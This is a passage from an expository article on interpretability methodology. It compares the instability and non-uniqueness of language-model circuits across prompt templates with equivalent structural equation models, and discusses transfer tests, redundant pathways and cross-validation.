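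Wu and colleagues tested whether sparse networks use the same circuit for every template, using models that other researchers had trained with most of their weights set to zero. The task was to close a string of computer code with the right kind of quotation mark. Circuits for different templates had an average overlap of 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in an ordinary model of similar quality, so sparsity had not made them more alike in this comparison. Among the sparse models, the overlap rose as the number of nonzero weights fell, but so did the overlap between circuits for different tasks. The overlap between templates may therefore have risen only because the network had fewer units to use across all its tasks.

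These overlaps are well above chance. The circuits contained about 5% of the network's edges, and two random circuits of that size would have an overlap of about 0.03. Two equally large circuits with an overlap of 0.31 share 47% of their edges and differ in the rest.

### Transfer between variants of a task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, directly tested whether circuits still work on other inputs, which edge overlap cannot show. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: the Mary-and-John sentences, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, which lists boxes and their contents and then asks, for example, what is in box D. The variants in each pair differed in one way, such as the number of names, the position of the box in the list, or whether letters replaced names.

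For each variant, they used EAP-IG on 600 prompts to find a circuit with 5% of the network's edges. They then tested it on 200 new prompts from its own variant and 200 from the other. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit was less faithful than the target variant's own circuit by more than a noise floor. To set the floor, they resampled the test prompts and measured how much a single circuit's score varied. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points.

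| Task | Pairs | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | Transfer neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary-and-John | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Circuits transferred both ways in 43 of 136 pairs, but three quarters of the 136 pairs come from entity binding, so that task largely determines the overall rate. Circuits for the Mary-and-John sentences, the field's standard example, transferred both ways in only three of 21 pairs, while those for sequence completion did so in every pair. How far a circuit generalises evidently depends on the task, so the overall rate is a poor guide to any particular circuit.

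A one-way transfer has at least two explanations. One mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on sums of three numbers also worked on sums of two, but one found on sums of two did not work on sums of three. A longer sum may need everything a shorter one needs and more. Rai and colleagues therefore treat only the seven cases where transfer failed in both directions as strong evidence of separate mechanisms. These cases include the change from names to letter labels such as "Person X".

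The noise floor reflects the choice of test prompts but not the choice of the 600 prompts used to find the circuit, which Méloux and colleagues showed can matter a great deal. A second circuit found on other prompts from the same variant might also fall short of the first. MacCallum and colleagues' design would supply the missing baseline by measuring transfer between two circuits found on separate samples of one variant. An unstable search may explain some of the smaller failures, but it is unlikely to explain the largest. In the language model Qwen2.5-7B, for example, a circuit for the first box in a list of eight had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that position and 0.27 on the last.

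Edge overlap was also only weakly related to transfer. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs of circuits that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way. Pairs that transferred neither way had a lower median, 0.45, but still overlapped considerably.

### One circuit for two tasks

A good score on new prompts does not show that a circuit contains a single mechanism. To demonstrate this, Rai and colleagues mixed the prompts of two unrelated tasks in equal numbers and searched for one circuit. In Llama-3.1-8B, addition and entity binding gave these results on held-out prompts:

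| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone, with the same number of edges. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. It was mostly a combination of two separate circuits, which could not be inferred from its score.

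With EAP-IG, all ten combinations of network and task pair gave mixed circuits with a faithfulness of at least 0.46 on both tasks. The older EAP gave mixed circuits that worked on both tasks in seven of nine combinations. In one exception, the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on entity binding, so the search had in effect found a circuit for addition alone. A search can therefore merge two mechanisms without warning, but it does not always do so.

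Holding out a random part of the data cannot reveal the merger, because that part is mixed too. For example, sleep might affect test scores directly in teenagers but only through attention in adults. If a study pooled the two groups and split the sample at random, both halves would contain teenagers and adults, so a model fitted to one half could predict the other half's correlations well while describing neither group.

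Researchers can separate the groups if they know what distinguishes them. If they don't, Rai and colleagues suggest scoring the edges for each prompt separately, clustering prompts with similar scores, and finding a circuit for each cluster. This completely separated mixtures of different tasks. Within a task, it also separated the variants in all seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction, though the researchers had set the number of clusters in advance. The resulting circuits divided clearly by variant in four of the seven pairs and less clearly in a fifth. Circuits from the same number of random groups showed a division in two pairs. For the other pairs, clusters were not consistently better than random groups. Clustering can suggest where to look for separate mechanisms, but researchers still need a transfer test to confirm them.

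### Three kinds of held-out test

"Held-out data" can mean three different things for a circuit, and each guards against a different error.

The closest equivalent of a second sample of people is a set of new prompts from the same templates. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) divides 60,000 Mary-and-John prompts by pairs of names, so that no pair used to find a circuit recurs in the validation prompts. Testing on new pairs exposes capitalization on chance, such as an edge that the search kept only because it helped with the names in the sample, but it cannot detect reliance on the wording, which is the same in both sets.

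Testing a circuit on new templates can show whether it depends on the original wording. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) looks for small sets of directions in a network's activations that carry out a task, and tests them on 27 new sentence frames filled with 40 new names, as well as on Wang and colleagues' 15 templates. A circuit that works on the original frames but fails on the new ones is specific to the original frames, even if the researcher describes the task more broadly.

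Another test is to use a different type of input, for which the proposed algorithm makes a distinctive prediction. Wang and colleagues' algorithm discards the name that occurs twice. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests it by adding a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary was happy", just before John gives the drink away. Both names now occur twice, so the algorithm gives no clear answer. If another sentence about Mary follows, her name occurs three times, and an algorithm that suppresses the most frequent name should wrongly output "John".

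Rai and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on a similar variant in which both names occur twice. It gave the right answer 68% of the time, against about 99% on ordinary sentences. The drop suggests that the network relies heavily on repetition. But repetition is probably not its only clue, because an algorithm that used only repetition would have to guess between the two names and would be right half the time. Testing new names in the old templates could not have shown this, because the right name occurs only once in each of them.

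| What is new in the test | Error it can expose | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Names and objects, in the same templates | Edges that fit accidents of the sample | Dependence on the wording |
| Templates, for the same type of input | A circuit tied to certain wordings | A wrong algorithm that gives the right answer on this type of input |
| The type of input | An algorithm that is wrong or incomplete | Failures on types of input nobody thought to try |

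Adding prompts makes each test more precise but doesn't determine which population of prompts the claim is about. Suppose removing an edge raises the KL divergence by 0.10 in sentences that mention the right name first and doesn't change it in sentences that mention it second. If half the prompts are of each kind, the average rise is 0.05, which is above ACDC's threshold of 0.04, so ACDC keeps the edge. If only 30% mention the right name first, the average is 0.03 and ACDC removes the edge. With a million prompts, both averages would be almost exact, but the two circuits would still differ.

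Survey researchers face the same question when they choose respondents, but they can at least try to sample from an existing population, such as the employees of a hospital. Nobody has a list of all sentences in which one person gives something to another. A researcher who writes templates for such sentences also creates the population, and so should state the templates as part of the claim.

### A flaw in the search or a fact about the network

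Researchers disagree about what it means when a circuit changes with its prompts. *Certified Circuits* (2026) treats the change as a defect of circuit discovery. On this view, the search is unstable if examples with equivalent meanings give different circuits, and the remedy is a method that guarantees the circuit stays the same under small changes to the dataset. Such a guarantee is valuable when the network processes all the examples alike, but otherwise a stable circuit may obscure a real difference in processing, as the mixed circuits did.

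Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, argue that the differences are in the network. Their method, ACC++, traces a circuit for a single prompt. For each attention head, it finds which earlier components cause the head to attend to a particular word, then works backwards through those components. It doesn't use a corrupted prompt or patching, so it avoids the choice of replacement values that affects other searches.

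The method was applied to Mary-and-John prompts with 15 wordings and both orders of the names. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clean clusters, one for each order, and the wording made no clear difference within them. In Pythia-160M, a language model of similar size, the circuits formed many smaller clusters, grouped by wording.

Franco and colleagues also found a possible reason for the two clusters in GPT-2 small. The same head copies the right name to the output in both, but it receives different signals in each. When the right name comes second, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. When the right name comes first, that mark would pick out the wrong person, so the head relies on broader cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues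 call them suggestive, but the clusters do not depend on them.

Some of the disagreement may come from how finely the circuits are described. Listing the heads here would show one circuit, while listing the signals shows two. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a similar trade-off between consistency and task specificity across six tasks and five models. Circuits made of whole heads and MLP layers were highly consistent within a task, but removing another task's circuit hurt accuracy about as much as removing the task's own. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their task but much less consistent within it. A researcher can therefore make a circuit look stable by describing it coarsely, but the result may be something that many tasks share.

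Wu and colleagues agree that the network really uses different circuits, but consider this a shortcoming. They argue that a person can solve every Mary-and-John sentence with one method, so a network that needs several has not learned the most compact solution. Because the number of possible templates is unlimited, they conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, and that changing a network's behaviour through a known circuit may fail on an unfamiliar wording.

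The warning about unfamiliar wordings is sound, but the larger conclusion does not follow from the number of templates alone, because an unlimited number of templates could still use a limited number of circuits. In GPT-2 small, 15 wordings in two orders produced two clusters, and a researcher could describe both. Researchers need to measure whether a short list of circuits covers a task in each network, since Pythia's many clusters suggest that the answer will vary.

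Different edges are also weak evidence of different mechanisms, since Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits that differ in structure but perform the same function. The evidence so far supports each side of the dispute in different cases. If circuits from two samples of the same template differ, and the difference shrinks as the samples grow, the search caused the difference. If circuits from different templates differ but each works on the other's prompts, the difference in edges matters little for the behaviour. There is good reason to attribute the difference to the network only when circuits transfer clearly worse between templates than between samples of one template. None of the comparisons described here includes all of these checks on the same circuits.

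### Cross-validation with prompts

Cudeck and Browne's procedure needs little change to detect capitalization on chance in circuits. It is also easier to use here than in studies of people, because a researcher can generate a full-sized validation set instead of giving up half the original sample. Repeating the whole search on ten or twenty fresh sets, as MacCallum and colleagues did, is also practical, at least with fast methods such as EAP-IG.

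To support a claim about a task, the researcher has to hold out whole templates. The number of held-out templates limits the precision of the result, however many prompts each one produces. If a circuit works on all five held-out templates, the researcher can be 95% confident only that it works on at least 55% of templates. If it works on 27 out of 27, this lower limit rises to about 90%. These figures assume that the templates are a random sample of the relevant wordings, but templates written by one research team are not.

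The scores should also appear separately for each template or type of input, because an average can hide a wording on which the circuit fails completely. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.9 on nine templates and 0 on the tenth averages 0.81, the same as the mixed circuit's average over addition and entity binding. Separate scores would not have exposed the problem with the mixed circuit, which did well on both of its tasks. Finding that problem required a new search on each group of prompts and a test of each circuit on the other group.

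Cross-validation also cannot correct an unsuitable measure of fit, because the researcher uses the same kind of replacement values on the new prompts. Geng and colleagues measured the effect with zeros as the replacement values, comparing pairs of circuits that a mask-based search found in pretrained models. In the pairs ranked wrongly by faithfulness, the more faithful circuit performed an average of 11.75 percentage points worse than the other on held-out prompts. A researcher who selects circuits by faithfulness should therefore also check how often the chosen circuit gives the full network's answer on new prompts.

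## Structural models that no covariance data can tell apart

Cross-validation can expose a structural equation model that fits chance patterns in one sample, but it cannot distinguish two models that predict the same covariances. The two repairs to the sleep model, the direct arrow and the error covariance, therefore fit equally well in any sample where sleep and attention correlate.

Luijben (1991), in *Equivalent Models in Covariance Structure Analysis*, calls two models equivalent if they can produce the same set of covariance matrices, each by varying its own parameters. Equivalent models therefore have the same chi-square and the same score on every fit index based on it. Bentler and Satorra (2010), in *Testing Model Nesting and Equivalence*, quote Hershberger's definition, which adds that this must hold "regardless of the data".

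That condition excludes models that only fit about equally well in one sample. Breckler describes a model of class attendance in which students' attitudes affect their intentions, and their intentions affect whether they attend. Fitted to data from 236 people, the model had a chi-square of 55.6 with 36 degrees of freedom. Exchanging attitudes and intentions in the diagram gave 56.3. Breckler holds that such near ties raise all the same problems of interpretation as equivalent models, which is true for anyone who has only that sample. But the gap between equivalent models stays at zero in any sample, whereas if the same correlations held in a sample ten times as large, the gap here would grow from 0.7 to about 7, enough to count as strong evidence by the usual convention for BIC.

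### Three variables and four graphs

Let X, Y and Z be standardised variables, such as sleep, attention and test score, with a correlation of 0.5 between X and Y and 0.6 between Y and Z. If Y is directly linked to X and Z, but X and Z are not directly linked to each other, the arrows can point in four ways.

In 1921 the geneticist Sewall Wright published a rule for calculating the correlation that each graph implies between two variables. As Chen and Pearl explain in *Graphical Tools for Linear Structural Equation Modeling*, one multiplies the strengths of the arrows along each route between the variables, then adds up the products. The sum leaves out any route that passes through a collider, a variable at which two arrowheads meet.

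| Graph | Implied correlation of X and Z | Change in average X if someone raises Y by 1 | Change in average Z if someone raises Y by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0 | 0.6 |
| X ← Y ← Z | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0 |
| X ← Y → Z | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| X → Y ← Z | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If X and Z correlate at exactly 0.30 in a sample of 201 people, the three graphs without a collider all have a chi-square of zero. X → Y ← Z has a chi-square of 18.9 on one degree of freedom, so the chi-square test rejects it.

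Chen and Pearl illustrate the collider with height and education, assuming that both raise salary and are otherwise unrelated. Among people with the same high salary, shorter people are then likely to be better educated, because something other than height must explain their salary. Similarly, X → Y ← Z implies no correlation between X and Z overall but a correlation of −0.43 among people with the same Y. The other three graphs imply a correlation of 0.30 overall and none among people with the same Y.

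The last two columns of the table show what would happen if a researcher set Y by hand, which means replacing the equation for Y with a chosen value. This disables the arrows into Y but not those out of it. Raising Y by one standard deviation changes only Z if the graph is X → Y → Z, only X if it is X ← Y ← Z, and both if Y is their common cause. One experiment on Y therefore distinguishes three graphs that no survey of these variables could. Patching sets the value of a unit in a network in the same way, although different circuits can still pass the same patching tests.

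### Why more data does not help

Equivalent models have the same misfit statistic T as each other at any sample size. In the original sleep sample of 201 people, where X and Z correlated at 0.45, each of the three graphs without a collider has a T of 9.60. With 2,001 people and the same correlations, each would have a T of 96.0. The larger sample would be stronger evidence against all three graphs but would not help a researcher choose among them.

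A second sample cannot distinguish equivalent models either, because once fitted to the calibration half they imply the same covariance table and so have the same error on the validation half. The single-sample index and BIC also score them equally because, as Luijben shows, equivalent models normally have the same number of free parameters.

Cintron and Thoemmes (2026), in *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models' Markov Equivalence Class*, point out that features of the data other than covariances can sometimes reveal an arrow's direction. Methods such as LiNGAM do this when the error terms are not normally distributed. The researcher then relies on an assumption about the errors' distribution, which may be no easier to defend than a causal assumption.

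### Finding a model's equivalents

Stelzl published four rules for generating equivalent models in 1986, and in 1990 Lee and Hershberger condensed them into a single replacing rule. In its simplest form, the rule lets a researcher reverse an arrow, or replace it with an error covariance, if the two variables it connects otherwise have the same causes.

In X → Y → Z, the arrow from X to Y qualifies because neither variable has any other cause. Reversing it gives X ← Y → Z, where the arrow from Y to Z also qualifies, and reversing that arrow gives X ← Y ← Z. The arrow from Y to Z did not qualify in the original graph because X directly affects Y but not Z. Reversing it there would have produced the collider X → Y ← Z.

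Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, give a criterion that a researcher can check by eye for graphs with no loops, no error covariances and no unmeasured common causes. Two such graphs are equivalent if and only if they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not linked to each other. Adding a link between X and Z leaves no such colliders, so all six ways of directing the three arrows without a loop are equivalent.

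The replacing rule also covers models with error covariances, but it can fail there. Chen and Pearl give a counterexample with four variables, in which A affects B and C, B affects C, and the errors of B and D covary. Since A is the only other cause of both B and C, the rule seems to allow replacing the arrow from B to C with an error covariance. In the original model, D correlates with C by way of B. After the replacement, D and C are uncorrelated, so data could tell the models apart. *On structural equation model equivalence*, which gives a more general condition for equivalence, nevertheless derives the replacing rule as valid. Both can be right if the rule is safe only under its original assumptions, in which case the counterexample shows the risk of applying it without checking them.

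Bentler and Satorra offer a test that needs no rules about arrows:

1. Fit one model to the sample and save the covariance table it implies.
2. Fit the other model to that table as if it were data.
3. If the misfit is zero and the degrees of freedom are equal, treat the models as equivalent.

For the sleep data, X → Y → Z implies a table with a correlation of 0.30 between X and Z. X ← Y → Z fits this table perfectly, while X → Y ← Z has a discrepancy of 0.094. The starting table has to come from a random sample or from randomly chosen parameter values, because models that usually imply different tables can imply the same one in special cases. For example, if X and Y were exactly uncorrelated, X → Y ← Z would also fit perfectly.

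Equal modification indices during a specification search suggest that two changes to a model may be equivalent, but Luijben proves that they do not guarantee it. In one of his examples, a single latent variable underlies two measured ones, and the model forces their loadings to be equal. Freeing one loading has the same index as freeing the second variable's error variance. But freeing the loading lets the model reproduce a negative covariance between the two variables, which it cannot do with equal loadings, so the two changes are equivalent only for some data. When two changes are equivalent for all data, Luijben concludes that statistics cannot help choose between them. If a program then frees whichever parameter it lists first, the choice between causal claims is arbitrary.

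### Equal fit with very different effects

Equivalent models can disagree about the size of an effect as well as its direction. Cintron and Thoemmes construct a case with a treatment, a mediator through which the treatment may work, and an outcome. The treatment correlates at 0.10 with the mediator and 0.74 with the outcome, and the mediator and outcome correlate at 0.47.

| | True model: mediator → outcome | Reversed model: outcome → mediator |
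|---|---|---|
| Treatment → mediator | 0.10 | −0.55 |
| Treatment → outcome | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Between mediator and outcome | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Indirect effect of the treatment | 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04 | 0.74 × 0.88 = 0.65 |

Journal reviewers sometimes ask researchers to reverse an arrow and see which version has the stronger indirect effect. In this example, that practice would select the wrong model. Breckler used significance in a similar way. In a study of 62 people, feelings and beliefs about something predicted behaviour, but the path from beliefs was not significant. Breckler reversed the arrows so that behaviour predicted feelings and beliefs, found that every path was significant, and took this as a reason to prefer the reversed model. The earlier example counts against this reasoning too, because it shows that a false model can have the larger coefficients, so significance is no better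 a guide than size to which model is true.

### How often authors mentioned the problem

Breckler reviewed 72 articles that applied these methods in four psychology journals between 1977 and 1987. Only one acknowledged a specific equivalent model, although Breckler judged that plausible alternatives were easy to formulate in most cases. Self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their attitudes from their past behaviour, supports the reversed model in the study of feelings and beliefs.

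In 1993, MacCallum, Wegener, Uchino and Fabrigar surveyed 53 published applications. They found that equivalent models existed routinely, often in large numbers, and that researchers almost universally ignored them. The number of equivalents alone proves little, because the replacing rule produces them mechanically and many may make no sense. They therefore also examined three applications in detail and found that equivalents could offer meaningful alternative explanations. Three cases are too few to estimate how often this happens.

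Later work suggests slow progress. *The Presence of Equivalent Models in Strategic Management Research* (2006) examined 109 studies and found that equivalent models were a cause for concern in most of them. Four years later, Bentler and Satorra still described equivalence as something researchers tend to overlook.

### Ruling equivalents out

For the sleep model, a researcher would be largely right to call most equivalent models absurd, since a test score cannot affect the previous night's sleep. Breckler accepts that theory or logic can often eliminate equivalent models, but wants authors to name them and give the reasons. Dismissing the alternatives is justified only if those reasons are good, and an author who has never listed the alternatives has not given any.

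Time order is the most common reason for preferring one model over its equivalents, but it rules out fewer of them than it seems to. Breckler discusses a study that measured men's attitudes towards violence several days before measuring their aggression in a laboratory. The order of measurement did not rule out most of the equivalent models, because the attitudes may result from years of earlier aggressive behaviour, or something else may cause both.

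Cintron and Thoemmes count how many models of a treatment, a mediator and an outcome remain after each assumption. Each pair of variables can have an arrow in either direction or a hidden common cause. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 models, or 25 without the two that form loops.

| What the researcher assumes | Models left |
|---|---|
| No loops | 25 |
| The treatment also precedes the mediator | 17 |
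| The treatment also precedes the outcome | 12 |
| The mediator also precedes the outcome | 8 |
| There are also no hidden common causes | 1 |
| No loops and a randomised treatment, with no other assumptions | 3 |

Even a complete time order leaves eight models, because it doesn't rule out hidden common causes. Randomising the treatment removes every arrow into it and every hidden cause it might share with another variable. If a pair of variables can have both an arrow and a hidden common cause, there are 109 models without loops, most of which can't be estimated from these data. Randomisation reduces the 109 to five.

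The models that remain can still differ in important ways. The two in the example above, with indirect effects of 0.04 and 0.65, both remain possible after the treatment is randomised, because they differ on the link between mediator and outcome, which the experiment did not manipulate. Cintron and Thoemmes find the same gap in a published experiment that randomly assigned people to read about different kinds of protest. The researchers then measured how disruptive people thought the protest was and whether they supported concessions to the protesters. It is fairly plausible that perceived disruption affected support, but much harder to believe that nothing else affected both, because the researchers had randomised neither. An experiment that varied perceived disruption directly would address this link, if it could do so without changing anything else.

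Where no experiment is possible, adding a variable can help distinguish equivalent graphs. Suppose street noise at night affects sleep with a strength of 0.4 and has no other connection to attention or the test score. If sleep affects attention, noise and attention should correlate at 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. If attention affects sleep instead, sleep becomes a collider, and noise and attention should be uncorrelated. This separates X → Y → Z from the other two graphs without a collider at Y. To separate those two from each other, the researcher would need a variable that affects only the test score. These data also cannot fully check the assumption that noise has no other connection to attention or the test score, and noise might disturb attention directly. Still, listing the equivalent graphs before collecting data lets a researcher include such a variable in the survey, when it may be impossible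 to measure later.

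## Different circuits and algorithms that pass the same tests

Two common sources of equivalent structural equation models do not arise in a neural network. The direction of every arrow is known, because activations in later layers cannot affect earlier ones. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats a network's computation graph as its causal graph. There are also no hidden common causes, because the input and the weights determine every activation and a researcher can record all of them.

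Different circuits can pass the same test because a network can contain several pathways that are each enough to produce a behaviour. Different algorithms can also match the same activations, because a researcher can describe those activations in more than one way.

### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied both ambiguities in networks small enough to test candidates exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They first searched for circuits by deleting everything outside each possible subgraph and keeping the subgraphs that still computed XOR perfectly, then looked for ways to read each remaining unit as a logic gate. They also searched starting from algorithms, writing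 down formulas for XOR and looking for units that matched the formulas' inner variables with an IIA of 100%.

In this network, 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. They had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. The search that started from algorithms tested only two formulas, but both matched the network, with a total of 159 alignment maps.

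A circuit can have hundreds of logical interpretations because its activations are numbers, while the variables of a logical formula are true or false. Suppose a unit outputs 0 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when one is true, and 1 when both are. The unit computes "A or B" if every value above 0.25 counts as true, but "A and B" if only values above 0.75 do. The later units rule out some combinations of such choices, but many remain possible.

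Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignment maps rose from 8 to 3,700. The medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment map. Even some untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations.

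Méloux and colleagues looked for conditions that would reduce the number of explanations. Training one network on several gates at once did so, but only up to four gates. Training on noisy inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the total number of readings from 107,000 to 285,000. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. Adding all the earlier layers to any of these gives a working circuit for the full network, so the full network has at least that many.

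These counts exaggerate the disagreement, however. In a second XOR network, four of 56 formulas matched, with twelve alignment maps. Two of the formulas, "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "not ((A and B) or neither)", used the same two units and differed only in which activations counted as true. The other two formed a similar pair. Treating relabelled versions as the same leaves two formulas and six maps. The remaining differences are more than labels, because either of two first-layer units could represent "A or B". XOR is also an easy test to pass, because it has only four inputs apart from noise.

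### Redundant pathways and self-repair

In language models, different circuits can pass the same test because the network has more than one route to the answer. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) distinguishes two forms of this. In overdetermination, several causes are active and each is sufficient, as in the unit that needs only one of its two inputs, so removing them one at a time reveals none of them. In preemption, one cause produces the effect and another takes over only when the first is gone, so removing them one at a time reveals the first but not the second.

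Wang and colleagues had found preemption in the Mary-and-John task, where some heads in GPT-2 small stay largely inactive until a researcher disables the heads that normally copy the name. McGrath and colleagues found similar self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements. In one example, they replaced the output of the attention heads in layer 18 with values from other prompts, and the heads in layer 20 then contributed more to the answer. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off units at random and so might have encouraged backups.

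Self-repair makes a component look less important than it is. Suppose a layer adds 5 to the right answer's logit. When a researcher removes it, a later layer adds 2 more than usual, and another layer that normally lowers that logit subtracts 1 less, so the logit falls by only 2. McGrath and colleagues observed both kinds of compensation, and for most prompts and layers, a layer's direct contribution was larger than the effect of removing it.

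Backups explain why a network survives damage. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, argue that several complete circuits also coexist in an undamaged network. They learned a mask over the edges of GPT-2 for the Mary-and-John task, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges from the first circuit. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, an overlap of 4.1%. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit scored the right name above the wrong one on every test sentence. Chen and colleagues then found 20 good circuits, and the part common to all of them kept shrinking as they found more. They also found a circuit of three edges, and still found good circuits when they banned any one of the three.

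These results show that different circuits can pass the same test. They are weaker evidence that the intact network uses all these circuits in parallel. When Chen and colleagues removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, although 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. If either circuit were enough in the running network, accuracy should have stayed high, unless the 96 shared edges are essential. The search may instead have found subgraphs that give the right answer only when the rest of the network is switched off.

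*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of a chosen group of neurons in pretrained language models, a more exhaustive check for alternatives but on a smaller scale. Alternative subsets were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. In one experiment, replacement with zeros and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. A list of equivalent circuits is therefore valid only for a stated method of removing the neurons outside the circuit.

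### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether circuits that look different also work differently. In their copying task, the network is given six words, then ten others, then the first five again, and has to supply the sixth. The rule is the same for rare and common words, so a difference between the circuits for the two would suggest that the network uses different mechanisms.

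They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training data and added a control condition that drew from all four. They made three separate sets of prompts for each of the five conditions and ran ACDC on every set in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

The circuits seemed to depend on frequency. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were bigger. In the largest model, they contained 3.2% of all edges, compared with 2.5% for the most common words. Circuits from the same frequency band also overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032 on the Jaccard index. But the overlap within a band was as low as 0.385 in the largest model, so frequency didn't explain most of the variation.

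The circuits differed much less in performance than in structure. In the largest model, they were right on about 88% of prompts from their own band and 86% from the others. Circuits from different prompt sets within a band were almost perfectly interchangeable, although only 21% to 27% of edges in the largest model recurred in all three runs. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. Requiring all five was too strict, because the remaining edges recovered 71% of the accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest.

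Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization and conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable subgraphs. Two of their supporting tests are less informative than they appear.

- They report that edges specific to one band helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own. In every model, though, the gain from these edges equals the whole gap between the edges common to all conditions and the complete circuit, while a separate analysis gives single-band edges almost no effect. The first test probably added all of a circuit's remaining edges, in which case it repeats the comparison of whole circuits.
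- They swapped internal states between rare-word and common-word prompts, and the output followed the swapped state at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. They did this at the layer where swaps worked best, which in one model was layer 23 of 24. By then the state may already contain the answer, so the swap would succeed however the network had computed it.

The circuits were also not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, rare-word circuits were right on 92.1% of common-word prompts, but common-word circuits were right on only 71.7% of rare-word prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. Results on a second task, subject-verb agreement, support their explanation, since rare-word circuits were not consistently larger on that task and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Circuits for that task also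 transferred well between frequency bands.

The best reason to trust the main result is a positive control, a case where the mechanisms are known to differ. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task in which the first symbol of the prompt selects one of two rules. The network must either copy a symbol from earlier in the prompt or, without using the prompt's contents, look up the answer in a table memorised during training. Seven networks learned both rules, and in six of those, disabling attention heads damaged copying but not lookup, while disabling MLP layers did the reverse.

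The same analysis detected the difference in those six networks. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 across prompt sets and transferred almost perfectly, while circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21. Components specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore distinguish mechanisms that are this different, but mechanisms in a pretrained model may share more components.

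### Keeping edges or keeping whole components

Two circuits are more likely to look equivalent if the test keeps original activations on edges outside the circuits. Edge-level evaluation keeps them only on the selected edges. Source-level evaluation keeps them on all outgoing edges of any component with at least one selected edge. If a search selects three of a head's 200 outgoing edges, a source-level test also keeps the original activations on the other 197.

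Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the difference on the edges that all five conditions shared. Source-level evaluation raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest, where accuracy with the edges alone was only 12%. A researcher who used the source-level score would have concluded that these shared edges were almost the whole mechanism.

Source-level evaluation is valid for the claim that certain heads matter, because that claim covers everything those heads send. It cannot support a claim about particular connections, because two circuits with the same heads but different edges get identical source-level scores.

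### Thin evidence and multiple causes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates two reasons why several explanations can fit, because they need different remedies. Underspecification means that the evidence is insufficient to choose between explanations. It mainly affects methods that predict a behaviour or a label without intervening, and the proposed remedy is to allow fewer explanations, for instance by limiting their complexity. Overdetermination means that the network really has several sufficient causes. It mainly affects methods that intervene, and the remedy is to query the network further, usually with more targeted interventions.

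Suppose a researcher has seen a unit only when its two inputs, A and B, were both true or both false. "A and B" and "A or B" then fit equally well. A preference for simple formulas might select one, but would not make it correct. If the researcher can supply a new input with only A true, testing it is better than relying on such a preference, because the two formulas predict different outputs.

New inputs may not help with overdetermination, and neither does a preference for small circuits. For the unit that needs only one of its inputs, x or y, a circuit with x alone and a circuit with y alone are equally small, and each omits a cause. Combinations of removals give more information:

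| Account | Output without x | Output without y | Output without both | What y does when x is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only x matters | 0 | 1 | 0 | No change |
| Only y matters | 1 | 0 | 0 | No change |
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 0 | No change |
| x does the work and y is a backup | 1 | 1 | 0 | Becomes active |

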